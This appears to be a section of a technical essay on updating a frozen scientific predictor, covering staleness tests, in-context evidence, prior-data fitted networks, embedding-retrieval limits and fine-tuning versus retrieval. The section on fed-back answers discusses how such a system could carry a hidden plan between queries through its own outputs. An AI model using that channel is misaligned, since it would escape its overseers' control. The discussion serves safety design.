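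*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after 31 March 2025. The models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time and human experts about 20 per cent. Giving the models background knowledge that experts had picked out, mainly from earlier studies, raised their accuracy by only about 3 points, so missing facts from the older literature explain little of the shortfall. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent however confident they were, whereas the experts' rose from about 5 to about 80 per cent as they judged a result more predictable. The log score heavily penalises this kind of overconfidence, which accuracy does not measure.

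In medicine, the verdict on a treatment can change as trials accumulate. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes tests of eight language models on questions about such treatments. Accuracy fell sharply when the answer depended on the current verdict, and the models often gave the old one because older literature dominated their training data. A retrained model could make the same error, because the new trial would be one document among thousands that still report the previous consensus.

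### Questions that differ, answers that leak

A before-and-after comparison tests the same model on different questions, so its score may drop simply because the later questions are harder. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) reported that nine recent models scored 6 to 24 points lower on puzzles posted after the cutoff than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. With only 56 puzzles in the later group, just the three largest drops exceeded twice their standard error, and the data could not show whether the drops came from memorized old puzzles, harder new ones, or both.

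Difficulty can also drift the other way. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on dated questions. As the questions' dates got later, accuracy fell on predicting which papers a scientific article cites and rose on questions about the news. *FOReCAst* (2025) reports no systematic fall in forecasting performance with distance from the cutoff.

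Results also depend on how the questions are written. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write multi-step problems from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.19 points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs. When the researchers instead blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection, the three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. They attribute the contrast to recall, since a model may recognize the wording of an abstract but not a rewritten problem. A test of staleness should therefore use questions that the old data could not settle, such as the outcome of a new measurement, rather than theorems that follow from known mathematics.

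A model may also have seen the answers to test questions during training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) separates memorized outcomes from real predictive signal in a language model's forecasts of company investment. The contribution from memorization vanished after the training cutoff, while some predictive signal remained. A test on questions from before the cutoff would have counted both as forecasting skill.

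Telling a new model to ignore everything after a certain date does not fully replace keeping the old version. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. It closed only 48 per cent of the performance gap between questions whose answers the models could have seen in training and those whose answers they could not. Models trained to reason at length left a larger gap than the others, even though their written reasoning almost never mentioned later events.

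To check whether question difficulty was the cause, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that quarter, had a Brier score of 0.136 (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither had seen, they scored 0.23 and 0.21 respectively. The models come from different companies and differ in more than their cutoffs, but question difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

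*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) suggests that a model's raw before-and-after gap can be mistaken for leakage. It subtracts from that gap the gap of a comparison model with a similar profile of scores. The raw gaps looked like leakage, but after the subtraction none was significantly above zero. This does not rule out leakage in the model, because the method cannot detect leakage of equal size on both sides of the dividing date.

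### Two versions, the same questions

Comparing a frozen version with an updated one on identical questions removes most of these difficulties. The nearest large experiment is by Thomas and colleagues, who trained a separate language model of 411 million parameters on each year of web text, in three collections that begin in 2013. They tested each model on text from the other years. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of the model trained on year s, the excess loss is

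ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) corrects for how hard that year's text is to predict. The loss here is the negative log score, so ΔL measures staleness loss. It grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, and was larger for old models on new text than for new models on old text.

Unlike a retraining round, which adds new data to the old, the experiment trained each model on a single year of text. Changes in the web and in how it was crawled also affect the numbers. In 2017, for example, the crawler that supplied all three collections greatly widened its coverage. The size of ΔL is therefore a poor guide to how fast scientific evidence goes out of date, but the same method could be used to measure this.

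For a scientific predictor, the developer would train one version on data up to one date and another on data up to a later date, then score both on results that became public after the later date, so that neither has seen the answers. Both versions need the same prior, architecture and amount of training compute, or gains from better training will look like gains from newer evidence. The developer could also train a second copy on the old dataset with a different random seed, since the gap between the two old copies shows how much difference chance alone makes. The same test works with small versions whose data stop at dates in the past, so nobody has to wait years for results. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions one such family, with a checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024.

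Dating the results takes care. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) dates papers by first submission, so that a later revision cannot move an old result into the test. Wu and colleagues searched several databases of papers and preprints and took the earliest date they found. A cutoff that works for one model may be too early for its successor. GPT-5.4's training data run to August 2025, so they may already include some papers that qualified for *SciPredict*. If the versions can search, their search results need checking for later facts too. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37 per cent of a sample of 10,000 search results still revealed such facts after filtering. New experiments are safer. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to machine-learning programs,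 ran 288 of them, and asked five models to predict the effects. Nobody had published the answers, though the underlying tasks were public competitions.

A single average would hide large differences between tasks and fields. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, the best model explained 49 per cent of the variation in outcomes overall, but 94 per cent on one task and 39 per cent on another. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 65 per cent in environmental science and 48 per cent in chemistry. Each field therefore needs its own figure and enough questions to support it. If a field's loss is as small as the chemist's, that means at least 75 to 100 outcomes, and *SciPredict* has only 405 questions across 33 subfields, or about 12 each. The figures also go out of date. For 19 open models on 12 dated sets of questions, Thomas and colleagues predicted next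 year's accuracy with about a third less error from the latest year alone than from the average of all earlier years.

The developer can separate the kinds of loss by running the frozen version again with the new records in its query, which shows how much it recovers without retraining (see the next section). Comparing each version's loss with the loss its own forecasts imply may expose a missing theory, as may asking about conditions nobody has tried. Harm estimates should be scored separately, because a good average over thousands of chemistry questions can hide a bad score on toxicity. Where possible, forecasts should be scored against direct measurements. A journal's conclusion is only a communication act in Bengio and colleagues' scheme, and scoring against it would reward the Predictor for forecasting what journals print.

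The test also scores how well each version's answers matched later events. If people acted on the forecasts, a developer who used that score to decide which version to keep would break the rule of consequence-invariant training. Sealing the forecasts avoids this, because answers that nobody reads until the results are in cannot have changed the outcomes.

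## Putting new evidence into the query

An exact predictor gives the same answer whether new evidence is in its dataset or its query, so frozen weights would not make its forecasts worse as long as every query included the new evidence. Once the query lists enough assays, the chemist's frozen forecast of 0.6 moves to 0.8 or 0.4, and she recovers the full 0.086 nats per forecast that she was losing.

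A real predictor recovers less. Queries have a maximum length, the network only approximates the posterior, and people who paste in results seldom say how they chose them. To measure the combined shortfall, a developer can score three systems on the same questions: the frozen version alone, the frozen version with the new records in its query, and a retrained version. If L is each system's average loss,

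share recovered = (L_frozen − L_query) / (L_frozen − L_retrained)

In the chemist's example, the frozen forecast has an average loss of 0.673 nats, and a fully informed one has an average loss of 0.587. If the records in the query reduced the loss to 0.61, they would recover about 73 per cent of the difference.

### When a summary can replace the data

Bengio and colleagues (2026) define the Predictor over a fixed family of queries "of bounded token length" (tokens are the word fragments that a network reads), but give no figure for the bound. Suppose one record, with its source, date and protocol, takes 100 tokens. A million-token query would hold 10,000 records, and a single drug-screening campaign can test many more compounds than that.

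Sometimes a few numbers can stand in for all the records. Take a coin whose chance of heads, θ, could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A particular sequence of n tosses with h heads has probability

θʰ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ

whatever order the heads came in, and the chance that the next toss is heads works out at (h + 1)/(n + 2). A thousand tosses take a thousand bits to write down. The number of heads takes about ten bits and leads to exactly the same forecast. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. A summary S(E) of the evidence E is sufficient if, for every theory T under consideration,

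P(E | T) = g(S(E), T) × k(E)

where k is the same for all the theories. Since k cancels when we rescale the posterior, only S(E) affects it. The chemist's two theories also have a sufficient statistic, the number of positive and negative assays.

The words "for every theory under consideration" matter because a summary that is enough to test one theory can lose the evidence about another. Suppose one theory is that the coin is sticky: the first toss is fair, and each later toss repeats the one before it with probability 0.8. The sequences HHHHTTTT and HTHTHTHT both have four heads in eight tosses. Under the sticky theory the first has probability 0.026 and the second 0.0000064, while a fair coin gives each of them 0.0039. So the first sequence favours stickiness by a factor of about 7, and the second counts against it by a factor of about 600. A record of only "four heads in eight" loses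 this evidence. Counting the repeats as well would fix this, but it would still lose evidence about a coin whose chance of heads changes as it wears down.

Scientist AI's prior covers causal models of any length written in natural language, mathematics or code, so almost any detail that a summary drops is relevant under some theory in the class. Most such theories are long and have tiny prior probabilities, so a sensible summary may lose little on average, but it can still leave out a crucial detail. For example, if the compound breaks down when heated, "eight of ten assays positive" hides this, while listing the temperature for each of the ten results might show it. A developer who has to summarize for the query should therefore keep the raw records for the next retraining round.

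### Saying how someone chose the data

Moving a record from the dataset to the query can change its meaning. In the formalism of Bengio and colleagues, each observation in Dₙ records both that a statement is true and that the data collection process selected it. By default, the query language can express only the first fact, though they note that it could be extended to express the second. Putting "The assay was positive" in the context therefore conditions on the result but not on its having been selected.

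Suppose the chemist starts from even odds between theory A, which predicts 80 per cent positive assays, and theory B, which predicts 40 per cent, and a laboratory then sends her three positive assays.

- If the laboratory ran only those three, the probability of A rises to 0.89.
- If it kept going until it had three positives and discarded everything else, it was bound to send that report under either theory, and A stays at 0.5.
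- If it ran ten assays and left out seven negatives, the probability of A should fall to 0.004.

A query that simply lists three positives gets 0.89 in every case.

The remedy is to state in the query how many assays the laboratory ran, when it stopped, and what it left out. If nobody knows the protocol, the scaffold can enter the report as a communication act ("the laboratory reported three positives"), which lets the Predictor account for laboratories' reporting habits. This doesn't protect against someone who selects true results to push the answer one way. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the dataset adversarially, and their guarantees don't cover adversarial queries.

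A typing error can make a record in the query directly contradict one in the dataset. The posterior is then undefined, as it is for a counterfactual that contradicts the data. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed that the guardrail reject such queries.

### Networks that take a whole dataset as input

Prior-data fitted networks are the clearest demonstration that a network with frozen weights can learn from data in its query. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced them. Such a network takes an entire dataset and a new case as its input, and returns the probability of each possible outcome for that case. Training goes as follows:

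1. Draw a task at random from a prior, for instance a coin with a random bias or a random function.
2. Use the task to generate a dataset of random size.
3. Hide the outcomes of a few of its data points.
4. Give the network the remaining data and ask for the probabilities of the hidden outcomes.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the negative log of the probability that the network gave to the true outcomes.
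6. Start again with a new task.

This leads to the Bayesian answer because the network's input doesn't identify the task. Among the simulated coins that came up heads 7 times in 10, the next toss was heads two-thirds of the time, so the best answer is 0.667, which equals (h + 1)/(n + 2). Müller and colleagues prove that, in general, the training loss equals the average divergence between the network's answer and the exact posterior prediction, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network.

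Scientist AI's inference network also trains on simulated worlds, but its simulations come from theories that the real data already favour, so the old evidence is in the weights. A prior-data fitted network trains on simulations from the prior alone, and all the real evidence arrives in the query. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that answers can't leak into training because the network does not train on real data. They also list as a drawback that the theory behind a prediction stays hidden.

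In the 2021 experiments, the networks nearly reproduced the predictions of Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose exact formula allows the results to be checked. On a harder variant without such a formula, the network came closer to the right answer than two standard methods and ran more than 200 times faster than either. The networks also omit the usual position markers, so reordering the data cannot change the answer.

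The best-known family, TabPFN, works on tables. Its prior generates random causal graphs and uses the values at their nodes as the columns of synthetic tables. The first version handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the current limits as a million rows with 200 columns, 100,000 rows with 2,000 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns. Within these ranges, the model outperformed its rivals in the company's evaluations, some of which used internal benchmarks.

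Other sources give lower limits. According to *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026), the software raises an error above 10,000 rows or 500 columns unless the user overrides it. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a limit of 50,000 rows for the earlier TabPFN-2.5, while Prior Labs lists 100,000. *RamanBench* (2026), which tests such models on the light-scattering spectra chemists use to identify substances, reports no systematic loss from exceeding the column limit alone, although the models did much worse than the best model on some datasets with dozens of classes.

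Computation is another limit, because the network compares every row with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of rows. A million rows take about 107 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. The network can then keep the processed table, which takes up about 7 gigabytes, and answer further questions in a few milliseconds or less.

That stored table persists between questions but holds no memory of earlier ones, because each question reads from it without changing it. An operator can delete the table and rebuild the same one from the data. A later answer is therefore the one the network would have given with the full dataset pasted in again.

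All these figures are for tables. The Predictor's context consists of statements in ordinary language, which can bear on one another in far more ways than rows of a table can, so results on a million rows of numbers are weak evidence of how many such statements a network could use well.

### Errors that more data does not remove

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of these networks into three parts. Context error comes from having limited data and remains even with exact Bayesian inference. Amortization error is the difference between the network's answer and the exact Bayesian answer. Prior error arises when real tasks differ from the simulated ones.

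One study measured amortization error by training a network on tasks whose labels came from small random neural networks, then comparing it with a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run, a near-exact reference. The reference did slightly better, and the gap was widest for dataset sizes that were rare in training. These were small datasets under one training mix and large ones under another. Some of the error in rare settings remained even with a bigger network.

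*Universal priors* (2026) also reports answers close to the exact ones, and describes what happened when the input was longer than any in training. The network then behaved as if it were using a tempered posterior,

P₀(T) × P(E | T)^α

in which the power α changes the weight of the evidence. With α at one half, the chemist's two positive assays would lift theory A to 0.67, where the correct figure is 0.80.

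Bengio and colleagues' accuracy argument for the Predictor assumes that its errors shrink on average over the queries people actually ask, and they acknowledge that some rare queries may still get overconfident answers. A query with thousands of new records could easily be one of those rare queries. Developers who plan to put new evidence in the query should train on many contexts of that kind and length.

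Comparing several copies of a network can expose some of their error, but not the errors they all share. Hülskamp and colleagues show that the average error of the copies equals the error of their averaged prediction plus a term that depends only on how much they disagree. Computing that term doesn't require the right answer. Averaging the predictions removes it, and this consistently improved predictions in the paper's tests.

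An error in the prior can be much worse. If a network trained only on independent coin tosses is given a thousand tosses that alternate perfectly, it will put the chance of heads next at one half. Another thousand will not help, because no coin in its training alternated by rule. Evidence in the query can only shift weight among the theories the network has learned to consider, and the correct one is not among them. The 2026 design partly remedies this by letting the Explainer propose new statements when a question arrives, but those proposals also come from frozen weights.

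Experiments outside the toy case give similar results. *Per-Bundle Statistical Limits and Learned-Prior Inversion in Multiplexed X-ray Imaging* (2026) describes a network that learned from one set of simulated bodies to expect high values along a certain path. On scans where that path ran through air and lung, its errors in some measurement bins were 2 to 20 times those of a baseline method. The paper concludes that a narrow, mismatched prior is worse than none. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) finds that a mismatched prior systematically distorts estimates of cause and effect.

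The mismatch can also be hard to notice. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that when the truth lies outside the prior, a network may give more weight to simulated tasks whose inputs resemble the real ones than to tasks that explain the outcomes better. Prior Labs has responded to the general problem by widening its simulations to include trends over time and tasks whose test cases fall outside the range of the data.

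### Testing whether language models update like Bayesians

General-purpose language models also learn from examples in their context, although nobody trained them on a stated prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. Suppose a Bayesian has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses and puts the chance of heads at 0.667. She then imagines the eleventh toss before forecasting the twelfth. If she imagines heads, her forecast rises to 0.692, and if she imagines tails, it falls to 0.615. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by how often she would imagine each outcome, is still 0.667. This is called the martingale property. Imagined data should not move a forecast on average, because they contain no new evidence.

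Falck and colleagues gave six models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 50 simulated coin tosses and had them generate more. When they generated 25, most passed by staying within the range of a reference Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. More drifted out of that range when they generated 100. With 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly, and GPT-3.5 failed under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short written records of symptoms and disease in 80 patients. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations.

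The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They also said that small errors accumulate over long runs of generated data, so a failure on such runs does not mean that each individual forecast is poor. The newest model tested dates from 2023, so the result may not apply to current models.

Evidence from newer models is less direct. In the forecasting studies described earlier, GPT-5.4 gained a lot from searching recent pages, while background knowledge chosen by experts barely helped models predict experiments. Neither result shows whether a model gave the new evidence proper weight.

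A developer can check a particular predictor with two simple tests that don't require correct answers. One is the martingale test. The other is to shuffle the records in the query. If their order carries no information, the answer should stay the same, and any change is approximation error. A network that ignored the records and always answered 0.6 would pass both tests perfectly, so the results are only meaningful alongside the share of staleness loss recovered.

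### Data blocks and fed-back answers

Putting data into a single query preserves much of the protection against hidden agency. Much more of it is lost if the scaffold feeds the system's own answers and their results into later queries, which Bengio and colleagues warned could turn the system into an agent. The two approaches compare as follows on the five protections.

| Protection | A block of new data, written from laboratory records | The system's own answers and what came of them |
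|---|---|---|
| No plan carries over between queries | Largely kept, since the system wrote none of the text | Lost |
| No record of the system's own situation | Weakened if the records show that people acted on earlier answers | Lost |
| Copies share no state | Copies can read the same block, and none can write to it | Lost if copies read one another's answers |
| No training signal from consequences | Kept | Kept while the weights stay frozen |
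| Repeatable answers | Kept if the operator stores each query | Kept for each call, though auditors must replay the whole chain to understand it |

Repeatability has a limit in both columns. The operator may have tested the frozen weights thoroughly but only with short queries, and a long block of new data can produce behaviour that no test covered. The tests therefore need to include blocks like those used in practice.

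Adding a model's earlier answers to the query gives up more protection than adding a data block and supplies less information. An earlier answer depends only on the weights, the earlier query and perhaps some random sampling. If the new query contains the same evidence, an exact predictor gains nothing from its earlier answer. A real model may still benefit, because an intermediate conclusion from a long calculation saves it from repeating the work. But the drift that Falck and colleagues saw began when models were given data they had generated themselves, so feeding answers back can also make forecasts worse.

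A scaffold that has to pass answers forward to later queries can limit how much information they carry. A probability rounded to two decimal places holds fewer than seven bits, while a page of explanation holds thousands. The rounded probability could still record the stage of a short plan, which might take only two or three bits, so rounding makes it harder to carry a hidden plan forward but doesn't prevent it.

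An experiment that the predictor itself suggested falls between the two columns. Its result is real evidence, but explaining how it was chosen would reveal to the system that people followed its advice. Valid inference requires only part of that explanation. If whoever chose the experiment relied only on evidence that the predictor also has, the choice adds no information about the theories, and the scaffold can leave out who made it. The scaffold must still report every result, including the failures, because dropping results according to how they came out biases the posterior, as with the missing negatives.

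## Retrieving evidence from a corpus

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the scaffold searches an external corpus of papers and measurements for each question and copies the few passages that look most relevant into the query. The corpus can hold millions of records, many more than fit in a query, and the predictor can use a new result as soon as a curator files it. Because the answer depends on the retrieved passages, even a good network can give a bad answer if the search is poor.

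### Five steps from a paper to an answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, give the settings of a simple retrieval system:

1. Splitting. A program cuts each document into passages of 1,000 tokens, with an overlap of 300 tokens between neighbours.
2. Indexing. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and stores it in an index.
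3. Search. The same model turns the question into a vector, and the program returns the 20 passages whose vectors are most similar to it.
4. Re-ranking. A slower network reads the question alongside each of the 20 passages and keeps the best four.
5. Reading. The language model receives the four passages and the question, and answers.

Splitting papers into passages can separate a result from its conditions. A paper might report that a compound inhibited an enzyme by 80 per cent, but give the temperature three pages earlier. If the compound breaks down when heated, a passage without the temperature is misleading. Scientist AI would also need the source and date of every passage, because contextualization records who made a claim and when. The simplest remedy is to attach the source, date and experimental conditions to each passage, and to store measurements as whole records.

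An index goes out of date if nobody adds new documents to it. The embedding model has its own training cutoff, so it may not produce a useful vector for a compound that chemists named last month. Re-ranking can only reorder what the search returned, so if the search returns 20 papers, even a very good re-ranker cannot recover the one ranked 21st.

The search can also bias the evidence. Suppose the corpus holds ten assays of compound 14, three positive and seven negative, and the chemist asks whether the compound inhibits an enzyme. Reports of inhibition may resemble her question more closely than reports of no effect. If the four retrieved passages include all three positives and one negative, the probability of theory A (80 per cent positives) over theory B (40 per cent) is 0.73. With all ten assays it would be 0.004, as in the earlier example of the laboratory that left out its negatives.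 The scaffold should therefore select assays by what a laboratory tested, regardless of the result. It could return every assay of compound 14, or a random sample with a note of how many there are.

A model can give the text in its prompt too little weight or too much. *FineTuneBench* (2024) reports that models don't reliably follow text in the prompt when it conflicts with what they learned in training, so a frozen model may ignore a new result it is given. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that larger models in the Qwen3 family learned better from examples in their context but were worse at resisting misleading ones, and that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 13.56 per cent on the benchmark. An exact predictor would avoid both errors because it would weigh each report by how likely that report would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

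### What embedding search cannot find

Most neural search systems represent each passage and each question as a single vector. The system scores a passage by multiplying the matching entries of its vector and the question's vector and adding the results, then returns the k passages with the highest scores. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fixed vector length lets such a system return the right passages for every possible question.

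Take n documents, and suppose that for every set of k of them some question should return exactly that set. Suppose also that each document in the set must outscore each document outside it by at least 2γ. All vectors have length 1. Now compare two different sets, S and T, with question vectors u and w. Some document a is in S but not T, and some document b is in T but not S. The question u must score a above b by 2γ, while w must score b above a by 2γ. Adding the two requirements gives

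(u − w) · (a − b) ≥ 4γ

Since a − b has length at most 2, u and w must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore never overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power d, so the number of sets, C(n, k), can't exceed ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ. Hence

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 numbers per vector if each question has two relevant documents. It rises to 425 for 100 relevant documents and to 3,296 for 1,000. The largest embeddings in research use have around 4,096 numbers, and web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000. So the bound matters most for questions whose evidence is spread over many records.

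The bound on vector dimensions matters less in practice because nobody needs to retrieve every possible set of documents. But it is a minimum, and real requirements are higher. When Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly against the correct answers, retrieving every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, while the bound gives 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that even ideal 1,024-dimensional vectors would fail to retrieve every pair from a corpus of more than about 4 million documents.

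The LIMIT test has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 questions is of the form "Who likes X?" and has two correct documents. The leading single-vector models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the correct documents in their top 100. BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, came close to a perfect score.

The bound does not fully explain this failure. A smaller version of LIMIT has 46 documents, which fit in 12 dimensions, yet models with thousands of dimensions still fail on it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) argues that a network may be unable to learn the right question vectors even when it has more than enough dimensions. *Latent Terms* (2026) attributes the weakness to how single-vector systems compute their scores. It extracts a keyword-like vocabulary from a neural search model. On LIMIT, searching with that vocabulary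 found 97.75 per cent of the correct documents within 1,000 results, against 87.95 per cent for the model's own method.

Other designs keep one vector for each token. The system finds the best match in the document for each token in the question, then adds up the scores. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs families of questions and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while a collection of vectors of manageable size is enough. On a benchmark built from these families, further training substantially improved multi-vector models but barely helped single-vector ones. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) describes a model that combines both methods. On the 46-document test, it ranked 91.4 per cent of the correct documents in the top two, compared with 19.0 to 54.3 per cent for single-vector models.

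Keyword search, by contrast, can miss documents that use different words from the query. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent and that of a Qwen3 embedding model by 38.9 per cent. A chemist who searches for "paracetamol" also needs the papers that call it "acetaminophen". It is therefore better to search a scientific corpus with both keywords and embeddings and merge the results. Measurements with fixed fields, such as a compound's identifier and the assay temperature, need neither method, since an ordinary database filter returns every matching record. A small collection can go into the prompt whole, without any search. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 documents and 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly.

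### Looking up one result

Retrieval works best when a single passage contains the answer. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, collected Wikipedia text about US events from August to November 2023, after their models' training cutoffs, and had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions from it. They compared retrieval from this text with fine-tuning, or further training, on it. Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the most successful kind of fine-tuning in each study in the last column.

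| Study and model | Unaided | With retrieval | Fine-tuned on the text | Fine-tuned on ten paraphrases (Ovadia) or on questions and answers (Yang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 |
| Ovadia and colleagues, Llama 2 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 |
| Ovadia and colleagues, Orca 2 | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, Mistral | 27.6 | 65.4 | 32.0 | 81.3 |
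| Yang and colleagues, Llama 2 | 27.8 | 67.2 | 32.9 | 83.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama 2 Instruct | 32.6 | 75.3 | 39.2 | 88.4 |

Retrieval added between 23 and 43 points. Fine-tuning on the plain text added at most 7 and made one model worse. Combining the two did worse than retrieval alone for all three of Ovadia's models. Fine-tuning on ten rewordings of each passage helped the models learn the facts, which suggests fine-tuning depends on repetition. A new scientific result usually appears in a single paper at first, and a search can find that paper as easily as one whose result fifty others have repeated.

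Fine-tuning on questions and answers beat retrieval, but Yang and colleagues' test favours fine-tuning. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same 200-token passages, so a training question could nearly give away a test answer. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make it hard to tell whether a model has learned the facts or the pattern of the task. The result does show that weights can take in recent facts when the training material resembles the questions people later ask.

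The test also favours retrieval, because the researchers wrote every question from text they had collected, so the answer was always available to retrieve. Fine-tuning a model of 7 billion parameters on new text alone is also a much weaker treatment than a full retraining round. Yang and colleagues made 20 passes over the new text, but they froze the model's original weights and trained only a small set of added ones. These experiments therefore show that retrieval beats a limited weight update for looking things up, but not that it beats retraining. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026), which tries to train a model to answer questions about a fixed set of documents without search, still describes recalling and updating facts in weights as unreliable.

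### Combining a few results

Yang and colleagues describe their 2024 questions as requiring several steps of reasoning, but a model wrote each one from a single short passage, so finding that passage may be enough to answer it. Their other test is a better guide because it uses QASC, a set of eight-option science questions that require combining facts, with a corpus of 17 million science sentences. Retrieval raised accuracy by about 30 points across seven fields. In chemistry, it raised the instruction-tuned Llama 2's accuracy from 39.2 to 73.5 per cent, while fine-tuning on the corpus sentences raised it only to 41.3 per cent.

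Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, show why it is hard for a model to combine facts stored in its weights. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either through fine-tuning or in its prompt, and then asked about what the facts implied. In one dataset, sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, while the model with the whole dataset in its prompt answered almost every question correctly.

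Prompting also worked better on simple syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. Its advantage was smaller on a larger dataset of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories, and it almost disappeared for categories that the articles stated only one fact about. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only one document in eight into the prompt, because longer prompts caused interference.

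They also found a way to close the gap, which is to have a model write out what follows from the dataset and add those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data matched putting the dataset in the prompt on several tests and beat it on some. This could be done without breaking consequence-invariance, since the inferences come from a fixed dataset and not from what happened after deployment. But it uses more computation in training, and any errors in the inferences would enter the training data.

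Lampinen and colleagues put the documents straight into the prompt. With a corpus, a search first has to find all the relevant ones. If it finds each relevant paper with probability 0.9, and misses are independent, it finds both of two papers 81 per cent of the time and all of five papers 59 per cent of the time.

Some evidence is also hard to find from the question alone. One paper may report that compound 14 blocks an enzyme, and another that heart muscle needs this enzyme. If a chemist asks whether compound 14 could harm the heart, her question doesn't mention the enzyme and has little in common with the second paper. Yang and colleagues' system searches only once and would probably miss that paper. The scaffold could search again using terms from the first paper or statements that the Explainer proposes. Each further search adds computation and may return irrelevant results.

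### Inferring a pattern from thousands of records

Some conclusions are not stated in any document. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a city it already knew and one of five cities given code names. None of the statements said which cities the code names stood for. When asked afterwards, with no distances in the prompt, the model identified the right city 56 per cent of the time.

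They also fine-tuned models on single tosses of biased coins. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. The models were poor at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave "80 per cent" a higher probability than those trained on the 70 per cent coin did. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.

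A search that returns four passages doesn't provide enough evidence to tell the two coins apart, because four tosses typically change the odds between them by a factor of only about 1.1. Even when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, more than the 122 tosses needed, it essentially failed on the coins, the cities and a logic puzzle.

Fine-tuning thus worked better than prompting for Treutlein and colleagues and worse for Lampinen and colleagues. The main reason is probably that training rewarded different things in the two cases. To predict coin tosses well, a network has to learn the coin's bias, so each toss pushes the weights toward the answer needed on the later test. Training on a sentence that runs from name to description rewards only predicting the description from the name, and nothing pushes the weights toward the reverse. When the sentence is in the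 prompt, the model can read it in either direction.

The conditions also differed, because Treutlein and colleagues didn't let the model write out its reasoning when the examples were in the prompt. A city can be located from three or four distances with some geometry, and a tally is enough to judge the coins, but both are hard to do in one step. The researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate inference through weights, didn't try to improve the results from prompting, and say they don't expect fine-tuning to do better in general. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 when the examples were in the prompt.

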